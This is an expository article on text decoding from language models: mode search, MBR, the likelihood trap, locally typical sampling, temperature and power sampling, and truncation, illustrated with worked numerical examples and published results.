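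Users of large language models often apply the same idea without calling it MBR. In self-consistency, a program samples several chains of reasoning for a problem, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most frequent answer. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR with a utility of 1 when two responses have the same final answer and 0 otherwise. Majority voting therefore returns the mode of the distribution over answers, where the probability of each answer is the total probability of all the chains that lead to it. They also suggest that MBR with a measure of word overlap can be interpreted similarly, as an approximate search for the most probable word counts. The objection to modes is therefore much weaker for coarser descriptions of a text than for exact token sequences.

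### A perfect model with a bad mode

Eikema and Aziz defended the models partly by showing that they fit the data reasonably well. Yoshida and colleagues argue that the fit could be perfect and the mode still useless. Suppose that N good texts could answer some prompt, all equally common. A small fraction ε of the training examples contain one of M bad texts instead, also equally common. A perfect model gives each good text a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad text ε/M. The bad texts are more probable when

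ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

A short sentence might have 20 good translations. If there are also 10 bad ones, the mode is a good translation as long as less than a third of the examples are bad. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts. If there are again 10 bad ones, the mode is a good abstract only if the share of bad examples is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰.

If one example in a trillion were bad, each bad abstract would be about 10¹⁷ times as probable as each good one, but plain sampling would still produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion tries. Yoshida and colleagues call such texts low-entropy distractors, because there are so few of them that each gets a relatively large share of the probability.

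Measured in bits, a good abstract has a surprisal of 100. A bad one has a surprisal of about 43, of which 40 bits are for the one-in-a-trillion chance that the example is bad and 3 are for picking one of the ten. Each additional bit of entropy in the good texts halves the amount of noise needed to make the mode bad. Longer and more open-ended tasks have more entropy, so bad modes should be a bigger problem for them, just as they are a bigger problem in translation than in grammar correction.

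Assuming that all good texts are equally common is a simplification. If some are more common than others, a bad text becomes the mode only if it is more probable than the most common good one, so the model can be noisier and still have a good mode. For a question with a stock answer, the model could be very noisy and still have a good mode.

Noise can also spoil samples and leave the mode intact, as in the example of the fallible typist. In a similar example by Yoshida and colleagues, each word of a good 100-word story has a spelling error with probability 1/10. The probability of a story without any errors is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is one story in 38,000. (The paper prints 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the probability of an error in every single word.)

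A few bad texts that keep recurring can therefore take over the mode without visibly affecting the samples. Errors that take many different forms can ruin most samples without affecting the mode, but low temperatures and truncation help against them. Yoshida and colleagues think that searching for the mode has looked worse than it is because it lacks a similar remedy.

### The exact modes of LLaMA models

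Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on larger models than anyone had before. Depth-first search normally stores the network's intermediate results for every partial text on the current path, which takes too much memory for a model with 7 billion parameters. They stored only a small part of these results and recomputed the rest when the search returned to a partial text to try another continuation.

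They took 1,000 instructions from a public collection and searched for each of three models' most probable response to each instruction. LLaMA-7B is a base model from Meta, and Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it that other groups trained further to follow instructions or to chat. They also tested a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode | Average probability of an empty output |
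|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, stories | 28.7% | about 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

LLaMA-7B thus had empty modes even more often than the Chinese-English MarianMT system (57.7%). The averages in the last column are geometric means, so they correspond to average surprisals of about 13 bits for LLaMA-7B, 16 for Alpaca and 19 for Guanaco. A response is less probable than the empty output if its surprisal is higher than the empty output's, and few long responses have a surprisal below 19 bits.

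Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a single fact. Its most probable response was "Gmail" when the prompt asked for the name of Google's email service, but was empty when the prompt asked about the best way to drink coffee. For Alpaca and Guanaco, too, the prompts with empty modes were generally the more open-ended ones.

Some non-empty modes were also useless. When the prompt was a family's message about keeping the cats away from a new puppy, LLaMA-7B's mode repeated the message word for word. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, such as the single word "guitar" for a question about how to learn the instrument. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". Fluent modes could also be false. One of Alpaca's modes, with a probability of 15%, was a sentence naming "Apache" by The Shadows as the first British instrumental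 to top the US charts, but the dataset's answer is "Telstar" by The Tornados.

### What lies beneath the empty outputs

If a few distractors hide the good texts, excluding them should reveal good texts that have a high probability. Yoshida and colleagues therefore looked for the most probable output with a chosen property, such as a given length. They used exact search for MarianMT and the story model, but only for outputs of up to 12 tokens, because searching for longer ones would have taken too much time.

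For a story about Sarah, who loves the night sky and gets a telescope from her father, the most probable ending was empty. The most probable 6-token ending was "Sarah never looked back." and the most probable 12-token ending was "Sarah was amazed by the beauty of the night sky." The team published the most probable endings of 8, 10 and 12 tokens for ten randomly chosen stories, and found all 30 grammatical and relevant.

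The translations were also mostly fluent when the fixed length was long enough for the sentence. When it was too short, many broke off in the middle. On a neural quality measure called BLEURT, the most probable translations scored 27.7 with no fixed length, 36.3 at 8 tokens and 47.9 at 12. The most probable 10-token translation of a sentence about Tata Steel selling a factory was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", an unrelated diplomatic title. It looks like a distractor from official documents in the training data, a kind that fixing the length does not exclude.

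These results are good evidence that highly probable text need not be bad. They are much weaker evidence about repetition, because a 12-token output has hardly any room for a loop. The loops in earlier experiments appeared in longer GPT-2 outputs, and nobody has found exact modes for open-ended text of that length.

For longer outputs, the team guided a beam search with a small network that estimates, from an unfinished text, the probability that the finished one will have the desired property. The search ranks partial texts by the sum of two logarithms:

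score = log P(text so far) + log P(property | text so far)

For comparison, they ran an ordinary beam search that could output the end token only at the desired length. With a beam width of 5 and the length of the human translation, the guided search found the more probable translation for 62.5% of sentences, and the ordinary search for 26.4%. The guided search also had a higher BLEURT score (63.9 against 59.9). An ordinary search often reaches the desired length in the middle of a sentence because it doesn't account for the ending in advance, as the guided search does.

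In another experiment, the property was a high rating from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Human raters preferred LLaMA-7B's guided beam search output in 55.0% of cases and its ordinary beam search output in 30.5%, with ties in the rest. Yoshida and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because a reward model does more than exclude degenerate text. Some of the improvement may come from the reward model's learned preferences rather than from texts to which LLaMA-7B already assigned high probability.

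### Which observations count against the model

An observation is evidence of model error if a perfect learner, trained on unlimited text of the same kind, would have behaved differently. By this test, the rarity of the mode among samples is not evidence of error, since the biased coin has the same property and its probabilities are exactly right. If about 1% of the training translations are copies of the source, a perfect learner's mode would usually be a copy too, so a translation model with that mode reflects a fault in the data rather than a model error.

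Empty outputs are harder to explain this way. Shi and colleagues removed every pair with an empty side from their training data, yet their systems still gave the empty output a probability of around 1 in 10,000. A perfect learner would have given it zero. Yoshida and colleagues say the empty endings from their story model are definitely model error, because its training stories were clean. They suspect that fine-tuning did not completely overwrite what GPT-2 had already learned about where texts end. The same may be true of Alpaca and Guanaco, whose fine-tuning data always contained full responses.

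A bad mode reflects a real error in the model, but the error can be tiny by the standard of training. Suppose a network wrongly gives the end token a probability of 0.0001 at the first step. Removing that error would reduce the surprisal of the correct translation by 0.00014 bits. A 20-token translation with a probability of 0.6 per token has a surprisal of 14.7 bits, so the improvement is about one part in 100,000. Maximum-likelihood training therefore barely penalizes an error that completely changes the mode.

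*The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024), a position paper, argues that errors of this kind are to be expected. A model has to handle inputs it has never seen, so it must reuse what it learned from similar ones. Some continuations that suited those inputs don't suit the new one, but they still get some probability. On this view, good modes are possible, but nobody should count on them. The argument fits the finding that giving each length its own end token nearly eliminated empty translations, since a single end token makes the network treat different endings alike. But it is still a hypothesis, and the paper includes no experiment to test it.

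The observations don't show whether the bad modes of LLaMA-7B, a base model, are errors. Some documents in its huge and varied training data may well stop after an instruction or repeat it. Without knowing how often that happens, nobody can say whether a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for an empty output is an error or an accurate estimate. Loops are also ambiguous, because even a perfect model would assign a high probability to further repetition once a text has repeated itself several times. They are evidence of error when a student model loops far more often than the teacher model it was trained to imitate.

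The samples provide evidence of error independent of the mode. If GPT-2 Large had learned the probabilities of web text perfectly, its plain samples would have the same perplexity under the model, on average, as human continuations of the same documents. Holtzman and colleagues measured perplexities that differ by the equivalent of almost 0.9 bits per token, so the model must have given too much probability to unlikely continuations.

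## Why do readers prefer text of middling probability?

Readers tend to dislike both GPT-2's plain samples, which are less probable than human writing, and its greedy output, which is far more probable. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how readers' ratings change between these extremes. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 words of a document, had it write 30 more tokens, and chose 100 continuations that ranged from very improbable to very probable. A pool of 146 crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

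Average ratings rose with a continuation's log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. For a prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation at −229 was a jumble of names and symbols, one at −86 was a sensible sentence, and one at −23 repeated the prompt. Zhang and colleagues call the low quality of the most probable texts the "likelihood trap".

If the logarithms are natural, a log probability of −58 over 30 tokens is a perplexity of about 7. Human text had a perplexity of 12.4 under the same model, so the best-rated continuations were somewhat more probable than ordinary human writing. The turning point is only approximate, because each point on the curve averages five texts and raters often disagreed. It must also vary between prompts, because for some prompts nearly half of GPT-2's plain samples were more probable than the turning point.

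### Two explanations from human communication

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human writing isn't the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be as informative as a conversation requires. A reader who expected every word of a text would learn nothing new from it.

An obvious statement can still be improbable, however. Everyone knows that kitchens have floors, but people write this so rarely that a model trained on their writing should give the sentence a low probability. Grice's point works best for texts that are predictable word by word. It also doesn't explain why readers dislike very improbable text.

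Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation for why readers prefer neither very probable nor very improbable text. High-surprisal words take more effort to process, while low-surprisal words carry little information. Speakers who want to be both efficient and understood should therefore avoid the extremes and spread information at a roughly even rate. They infer that text people perceive as human-like should have a surprisal close to the entropy of natural language, and call this the expected information hypothesis.

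Part of the hypothesis follows from the counting argument, without any theory of communication. Human texts are samples from the distribution of human writing, so most long texts of one kind should have a surprisal near the entropy, whatever their writers were trying to do. The more substantial claim is that readers find a text less natural when its surprisal is far from the entropy in either direction.

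### Testing the hypothesis on stories and summaries

To test this, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to write short stories and used the BART network to summarise news articles. They generated text with greedy decoding, beam search, plain sampling, truncated sampling and MBR. For each method and task, five people rated 200 outputs from 0 to 7. They estimated the model's entropy for each story prompt or article from 100 plain samples.

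The human stories and the best-rated machine stories had surprisal close to the entropy, while the worst-rated stories had much lower surprisal. Highly rated texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than plain samples did. Texts inside that range also had higher average ratings than texts outside it. Both differences were statistically significant.

This is good evidence that readers dislike text that is too probable. It provides little evidence about how they judge text that is too improbable, because fewer than 5% of the rated texts were of that kind. The reason for the dislike is also uncertain. Very probable stories come mainly from greedy decoding and beam search, which also produce loops, so the raters may have objected to repetition rather than to low surprisal.

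A surprisal near the entropy is not enough to make a text good. Plain samples usually have it, yet they did worst when Zhang and colleagues compared common decoding methods using over 38,000 paired ratings. This result is consistent with the hypothesis, under which human-like text has a surprisal near the entropy but text with that surprisal isn't necessarily good.

Zhang and colleagues blame the training objective for the poor samples. Training pushes a model to give good text a high probability, but does much less to ensure that all probable text is good. The resulting errors can spoil both the samples and the most probable sequence, so they could explain, without any theory of communication, why quality falls at both ends of the curve.

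### Locally typical sampling

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a decoding method. It proposes that each word in natural text, and not only the text as a whole, has a surprisal close to its expected value. At each step, this expected value is the conditional entropy H, the entropy of the next-token distribution given the text so far.

1. Compute H.
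2. For each token v, compute the distance between its surprisal and the entropy, | −log₂ p(v) − H |.
3. Starting with the smallest distance, keep tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen mass τ.
4. Rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens and draw one, as in top-p sampling.

In the earlier example of the word after "so long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.75 bits.

| Word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Distance from 1.75 | Rank |
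|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 1.18 | 0.57 | 2 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.60 | 0.15 | 1 |
| your | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.99 | 3 |
| that | 0.08 | 3.64 | 1.89 | 4 |

With τ = 0.2, a value that the team used for stories, the program keeps only "the" and drops "all", the most probable word. Top-p sampling with p = 0.2 would keep only "all". With τ = 0.9, the program keeps "the", "all" and "your", the same words that top-p sampling keeps at p = 0.9.

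The method lets surprisal follow the entropy, which may be close to zero in the middle of a name and several bits at the start of a sentence, so information isn't spread evenly in the everyday sense. Mirostat, an earlier method, comes closer to an even rate because it targets a fixed surprisal per token.

### Typical texts without typical tokens

A sequence can be typical even though none of its steps is. Each toss of the biased coin has a surprisal more than 0.39 bits away from the coin's entropy, and long runs are typical only because the surprisals of heads and tails average out.

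Locally typical sampling can produce the most probable sequence, even though it was designed to avoid overly probable text. With this coin, the surprisal of heads is closer to the entropy than that of tails, so for any τ up to 0.75 the method keeps only heads and produces an unbroken run of them, which is the mode.

Meister and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of typicality are not strongly related in general. They argue for the token-level kind from how people use language. For example, very predictable words in the second half of a sentence don't make up for a grammatical mistake in the first. They also measured the difference between surprisal and conditional entropy for each token of human text, and found that the distribution of these differences peaked near zero.

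That measurement is weaker support than it seems. If a model's probabilities are accurate, the difference between surprisal and entropy averages zero for any text drawn from the same distribution. Many tokens are also easy to predict, so their surprisal and entropy are both close to zero.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides better evidence that single tokens matter. They paired texts with the same total probability, one from plain sampling and one from sampling at temperature 0.7. Raters clearly preferred the texts sampled at 0.7, so total probability doesn't determine quality. One possible reason is that a plain sample can reach the same total by combining a few very unlikely tokens with many likely ones.

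### Little advantage in practice

Meister and colleagues had five crowdworkers rate 200 stories and 200 summaries for each decoding method, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores, with standard errors of 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries.

| Source of the text | Stories | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 4.27 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.32 |
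| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 4.31 |
| Temperature 1 | 4.13 | 4.29 |
| Mirostat | 4.12 | not tested |
| Beam search, width 5 | not tested | 4.35 |

Locally typical sampling had the highest story score, but its lead was about the size of the standard error. Those scores match the team's separate figures for GPT-2 Medium. With GPT-2 Large, Mirostat averaged 4.40, human writers 4.39 and locally typical sampling at most 4.38. Raters also scored sampling at temperature 1 as highly as human stories, so the test may not have been sensitive enough to separate the methods. Locally typical sampling had a clearer advantage in repetition, which stayed near the human level for most values of τ, whereas many settings of top-k and top-p made the text too repetitive.

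Later work found almost no difference between locally typical sampling and top-p sampling at comparable settings. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens in human-written texts each truncation rule would have excluded. Averaged over five open models, both methods excluded 8.8% of the tokens at a mass of 0.9 and 4.7% at 0.95. With τ = 0.2, locally typical sampling excluded 54.9%, so a program using that setting could not have chosen most of the tokens that people wrote.

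The team also trained detectors to distinguish machine text from human text by its predictability and variety of wording. For both GPT-2 XL and Qwen2-7B, the detectors identified text from the two sampling methods almost equally well. These experiments didn't measure readers' preferences, but they give no reason to expect locally typical text to seem more human.

The results also count against a strict version of the token-level hypothesis. Human writers usually choose a word that the model ranks first or second, but sometimes they choose one far down the list, whose surprisal is well above the entropy. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia text, where human writers chose words ranked third or lower more often than the standard sampling methods did.

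### Tasks with one right answer

Readers sometimes rate very probable text highly. In the summarisation test, beam search scored highest, slightly above human summaries. Its output had a perplexity of 1.39 under the model, compared with 10.29 for the human summaries. The source article limits what a good summary can contain, and the beam search summaries were no more repetitive than most of the others. This suggests that readers accept very probable text when it is accurate and doesn't loop.

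Translation is less of a problem for the token-level hypothesis. Meister and colleagues point out that translation networks trained without label smoothing tend to have low conditional entropy. Suppose the most probable next word has probability 0.9 and one alternative has 0.1. The entropy is then 0.47 bits, and the surprisal is 0.15 bits for the most probable word and 3.3 bits for the alternative. Locally typical sampling would favour the most probable word, as greedy decoding does, because its surprisal is much closer to the entropy.

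Locally typical sampling can do worse than greedy decoding when a question has one right answer but the model is unsure of it. Suppose a model gives the correct year of some event a probability of 0.3 and each of ten wrong years 0.07. The entropy is 3.2 bits. The correct year has a surprisal of 1.7 bits and each wrong year has 3.8, so the wrong years are closer to the entropy. With τ = 0.2, locally typical sampling keeps three wrong years and drops the correct one, while greedy decoding picks the correct year. The wrong years are more informative in the sense of having higher surprisal, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to know the year.

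### Evidence from newer models

Readers still rate open-ended text produced by beam search poorly. In 300 human ratings that Garcés Arias and colleagues analysed, it averaged 2.00 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human text. But human-like statistics didn't guarantee quality, since the ratings had almost no correlation with how confidently a detector classified a text as machine-written.

For models trained on human preferences, the relationship can reverse depending on whether we compare single texts or large collections. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

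log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Here p is the model before preference training and q is the model after it. The reward r(y) is a score from a network that predicts human preferences, and β and Z are constants. In a large collection of texts drawn from q, the average of log q(y) is close to the negative of q's entropy, which is fixed. So if one such collection has a higher average log p(y) than another, its average reward must be lower.

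Tan and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 2 7B. Single texts with a higher probability under the original model tended to have a higher reward (rank correlation 0.38). Across collections of texts, however, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93. The second figure calls for some caution because the team resampled its 50,000 collections from only 25 sets of texts, generated with different sampling settings. The formula strictly applies only to samples from q itself, and most of those settings alter q. The reward is also only a stand-in for readers' opinions.

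*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared human fiction with continuations that 28 models produced by plain sampling. The quality scores again came from a network, this one trained on expert writers' preferences. Text with higher surprisal tended to score slightly higher, with average rank correlations of 0.07 for human continuations and 0.11 for model continuations. In about a third of the combinations of model and story collection, quality peaked at a high surprisal and then fell, but accounting for this curve explained less than 1% more of the variation in the scores.

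This trend is the opposite of most of the 2020 curve, where ratings rose with probability. Sui's explanation is that newer models, especially those trained to follow instructions, mostly write text on the overly probable side of the peak. Even base models typically assigned the next sentence of a human story about twice the surprisal of the sentence they sampled in its place. Plain samples from GPT-2 Large, however, were more surprising than human text. A model's own entropy is therefore an unreliable target for good writing, because it can be too high in one model and too low in another.

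## What do temperature and top-p sampling do to whole texts?

If a model's entropy is too high or too low for good writing, engineers can adjust it with temperature and truncation. Both change one next-token distribution at a time. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token at each step more probable, but it can make the most probable text less probable, as it does in the tree of twelve texts.

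At T = 0.5, the program squares the next-token probabilities and rescales them. The probability that the first token is A rises from 0.6 to 0.692, and the probability that it is B falls from 0.4 to 0.308. After B, the probability of C rises from 0.9 to 0.988. The probability of the mode, BC, therefore falls from 0.36 to 0.308 × 0.988 = 0.30. If we instead square the probabilities of the twelve complete texts and rescale once, the probability of BC rises to 0.78.

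| | Unaltered | Each token cooled, T = 0.5 | Whole texts cooled, T = 0.5 | Top-p, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0 |
| BD | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ten texts beginning with A, together | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Entropy of the whole text (bits) | 3.15 | 3.22 | 1.54 | 2.32 |

Top-p sampling with p = 0.5 removes BC, because A alone has more than half of the probability for the first token. It also removes five of the ten texts that begin with A.

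### Why cooling tokens favours uncertain branches

*Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference between the two kinds of cooling to the rescaling. Cooling whole texts divides every squared probability by the same number. Cooling tokens divides at each step by the sum of the squared probabilities at that step, which is small when the next token is uncertain. Squaring makes BC 36 times as probable as any text that begins with A. With token cooling, the second step divides BC by 0.82 and the A text by 0.10, so BC ends up only 4.4 times as probable, compared with 6 times before cooling.

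Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the correction that would turn one kind of cooling into the other. Let α = 1/T. To sample from the cooled distribution over whole texts, a program has to choose each next token v with probability proportional to

p(v | text so far)^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ P(completion | text so far, v)^α

The sum runs over every way the text could continue after v. For α = 2, ζ(v) is the probability that two independently sampled completions would be identical. In the tree, it is 0.10 after A and 0.82 after B. The weights are 0.36 × 0.10 = 0.036 for A and 0.16 × 0.82 = 0.131 for B, so B gets 78% of the probability. Token-level cooling leaves out ζ, so it doesn't account for how the probability is divided further down each branch.

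Token-level cooling can also give equally probable texts different probabilities. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigns probability 0.3 to each of "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", and the remaining 0.1 to irrelevant answers. Two of the good answers start with "tap", so the first word is "tap" with probability 0.6 and "close" with probability 0.3. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 to suppress the irrelevant answers therefore also reduces "close door" to about 6% and raises the other two to about 47% each. Cooling whole texts would keep all three equal, at about a third each.

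Lowering the temperature at each token can make whole texts more varied. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that lowering the temperature of a single distribution never raises its entropy, but they also construct a two-token model in which lowering it at each token sometimes raises the entropy of the whole text. The tree's entropy also rises, from 3.15 bits at T = 1 to 3.42 bits at T = 0.25, because a lower temperature favours A, and the step after A is the most uncertain one. In real models, lowering the temperature usually makes outputs more alike, and nobody has established how often the opposite happens.

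### Sampling from a power of the distribution

The cooled distribution over whole texts is called the power distribution, because it raises each text's probability to the power α before rescaling. It matches plain sampling at α = 1 and approaches mode-seeking decoding as α grows. A program can't sample from it directly, since the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates it with a Markov chain, a procedure that repeatedly revises a text at random.

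1. Write a block of 192 tokens with ordinary sampling at T = 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the new text with the old one and decide at random whether to accept it, with the probability given below.
4. After ten such attempts, add another block and continue, up to 3,072 tokens.

The acceptance probability is

min{ 1, [P(new)^α × q(old)] / [P(old)^α × q(new)] }

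where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version from the other. The unknown sum cancels out of this ratio. With enough attempts, the chain produces texts with the probabilities of the power distribution.

Karan and Du used α = 4 on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions). They compared the results with those of the same models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

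| Model and test | Unaltered | T = 0.25 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling, which requires no training, came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. But ordinary token-level cooling accounts for most of the improvement, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. So although cooling tokens can lead away from the most probable sequence, it evidently led to better answers most of the time on these tasks.

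The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because the number of tokens it generates grows with the square of the answer's length. At the average length of 679 tokens on MATH500, it generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. By the same formula, it would generate 130 times as many for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

Several later methods reduce the computation required. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ by sampling eight short continuations for each of eight candidates. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this took 0.22 minutes per MATH500 problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for the Markov chain, and accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the next token is uncertain and reports speedups of up to 12.6 times. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains the model to imitate the power distribution,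 so a single ordinary sample is enough. This raised accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23 points over the original model at the same temperature.

### Do these methods reach the power distribution?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that power sampling methods do not sample accurately from their target distribution with practical amounts of compute. At high α, the Markov chain in effect accepted new text only if it was more probable than the old text. The Power-SMC method keeps a pool of partial texts and copies the ones with the largest weights. In a run with 64 partial texts, the final texts descended from only six distinct beginnings.

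A much simpler method did nearly as well as Power-SMC. Every 64 tokens, it kept the four most probable of 16 partial texts and copied them. With the base model Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for sampling each token at T = 0.25. The simpler method is essentially a randomised beam search, so the benefit seems to come from searching for probable texts rather than from matching the power distribution.

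To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it closely. The instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B improved to 78.4% on MATH500, 3 points higher than with token-level cooling, but the base model collapsed into very short answers.

For example, suppose a model gives the empty output a probability of 0.0001 and divides the rest equally among N other texts. At α = 4, each text's probability is raised to the fourth power, so the empty output has a weight of 10⁻¹⁶ and the others have a combined weight of about N × N⁻⁴ = N⁻³. Once N exceeds about 215,000, the empty output has more than half of the probability in the power distribution. That many equally likely texts correspond to about 18 bits of entropy, which an open-ended answer can reach within a few dozen tokens. Cooling the tokens to T = 0.25, by contrast, makes the empty output rarer than one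 in a trillion, provided that some other first token has a probability of at least 0.1.

The Markov chain can also shorten texts for a reason unrelated to the power distribution. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, noticed that Karan and Du's program rewrites a text only up to its current length. Once it accepts an early ending, it can't make the text longer again. They fixed this and ran several chains that used different values of α and could exchange texts. On MATH500, their method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 83.9% to 88.0%, whereas the original power sampling lowered it to 82.2%. A single corrected chain with the same computing budget reached 85.6%. Better exploration therefore seems to help, at least for models that have already learned in post-training how long an answer should be.

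Power sampling can also make majority voting less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined the two methods, and accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose three different solutions lead to the correct answer, each with probability 0.2, and one faulty solution has probability 0.3. Voting favours the correct answer by 0.6 to 0.3. Raising each solution's probability to the power α = 4 gives the three correct solutions a combined weight of 0.0048 and the faulty one 0.0081, so voting now favours the wrong answer. Power sampling has the same weakness as searching for the mode, because both favour an answer with one dominant wording over an answer whose probability is spread across many wordings.

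### How much truncation removes

Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes up to 5% of the probability at each step, so it can exclude far more than 5% of what the model would write over a long text. If the kept tokens had exactly 0.95 of the probability at each of 200 steps, a sample from the untruncated model would have a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.0035%, of containing no excluded token. Top-p would therefore give zero probability to nearly everything the untruncated model writes at that length.

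In practice, the share of plain samples that contain no excluded token is larger, because the kept tokens often have a combined probability above 0.95. For example, when one token has a probability of 0.99, the program keeps all of it. If the kept probability averaged 0.98 per step, the share would be about 1.8%.

The excluded texts need not look strange. In the first calculation, a plain sample of 200 tokens contains ten excluded tokens on average. Similarly, Garcés Arias and colleagues measured a rate of 4.7% in human writing for top-p at 0.95, which means that a human passage of 200 tokens contains about nine tokens that the program could not have chosen.

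Truncation also changes the relative probabilities of the texts that remain. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps both first tokens in the tree but only two of the ten tokens after A. Rescaling at that step raises the probability of each remaining text that starts with A from 0.06 to 0.30, while BC stays at 0.36. If we instead removed the same texts and rescaled all the others equally, BC would have probability 0.69 and each remaining A text 0.12.

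*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) proves that the divergence between these two versions can be arbitrarily large. With top-p, a step that keeps at least 0.95 of the probability can raise a text's probability by at most about 5%, but top-k has no such limit. Yet in most of the paper's experiments, the version that preserved the relative probabilities produced worse text, plausibly because it favours predictable passages, where the excluded tokens have little probability. If a repetitive passage keeps 0.999 of the probability at each of 200 steps and an open-ended one keeps 0.95, rescaling both by the same amount favours the repetitive passage by a factor of about 23,000 compared with rescaling at every step.

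### The case for cutting the tail

The argument for truncation is that the model's small probabilities are unreliable. If they were accurate, truncation would be hard to justify. Their unreliability matters more in long texts because each token is another chance to sample an unlikely one. If 1% of the probability at each step belongs to tokens that would ruin the text, only 13% of 200-token samples avoid them all.

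*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) proposes one explanation. The training loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a token that then occurs, so a model should spread a little probability over every token, including those that could never occur. The paper describes the model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution, and truncation as an attempt to remove the smoothing distribution.

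By this standard, top-p often sets its cutoff in the wrong place. After "Donald" at the start of a document, it can remove every continuation except "Trump", although many other surnames are possible. The team's method, eta-sampling, removes tokens below a probability threshold that is lower when next-token entropy is high. It also broke out of repetition better than earlier methods.

A second explanation comes from the network's structure. A network computes the logits for its whole vocabulary from a vector with far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can't represent every possible distribution over those tokens. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson and colleagues used this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, to explain why truncation works. They proved that if the resulting errors are small enough, a suitable threshold leaves only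 tokens that can occur, but any such threshold also discards some tokens that can occur.

These arguments concern single tokens, but *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) tested whole sequences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so the researchers used a trained language model as an artificial language with known probabilities. They sampled text from it, trained new networks on the samples, and compared the new networks' estimates with the original model's probabilities.

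The networks underestimated the probability of sequences from the language, and the error was worse for rarer sequences. They overestimated the probability of ill-formed sequences, which the team made by altering real ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

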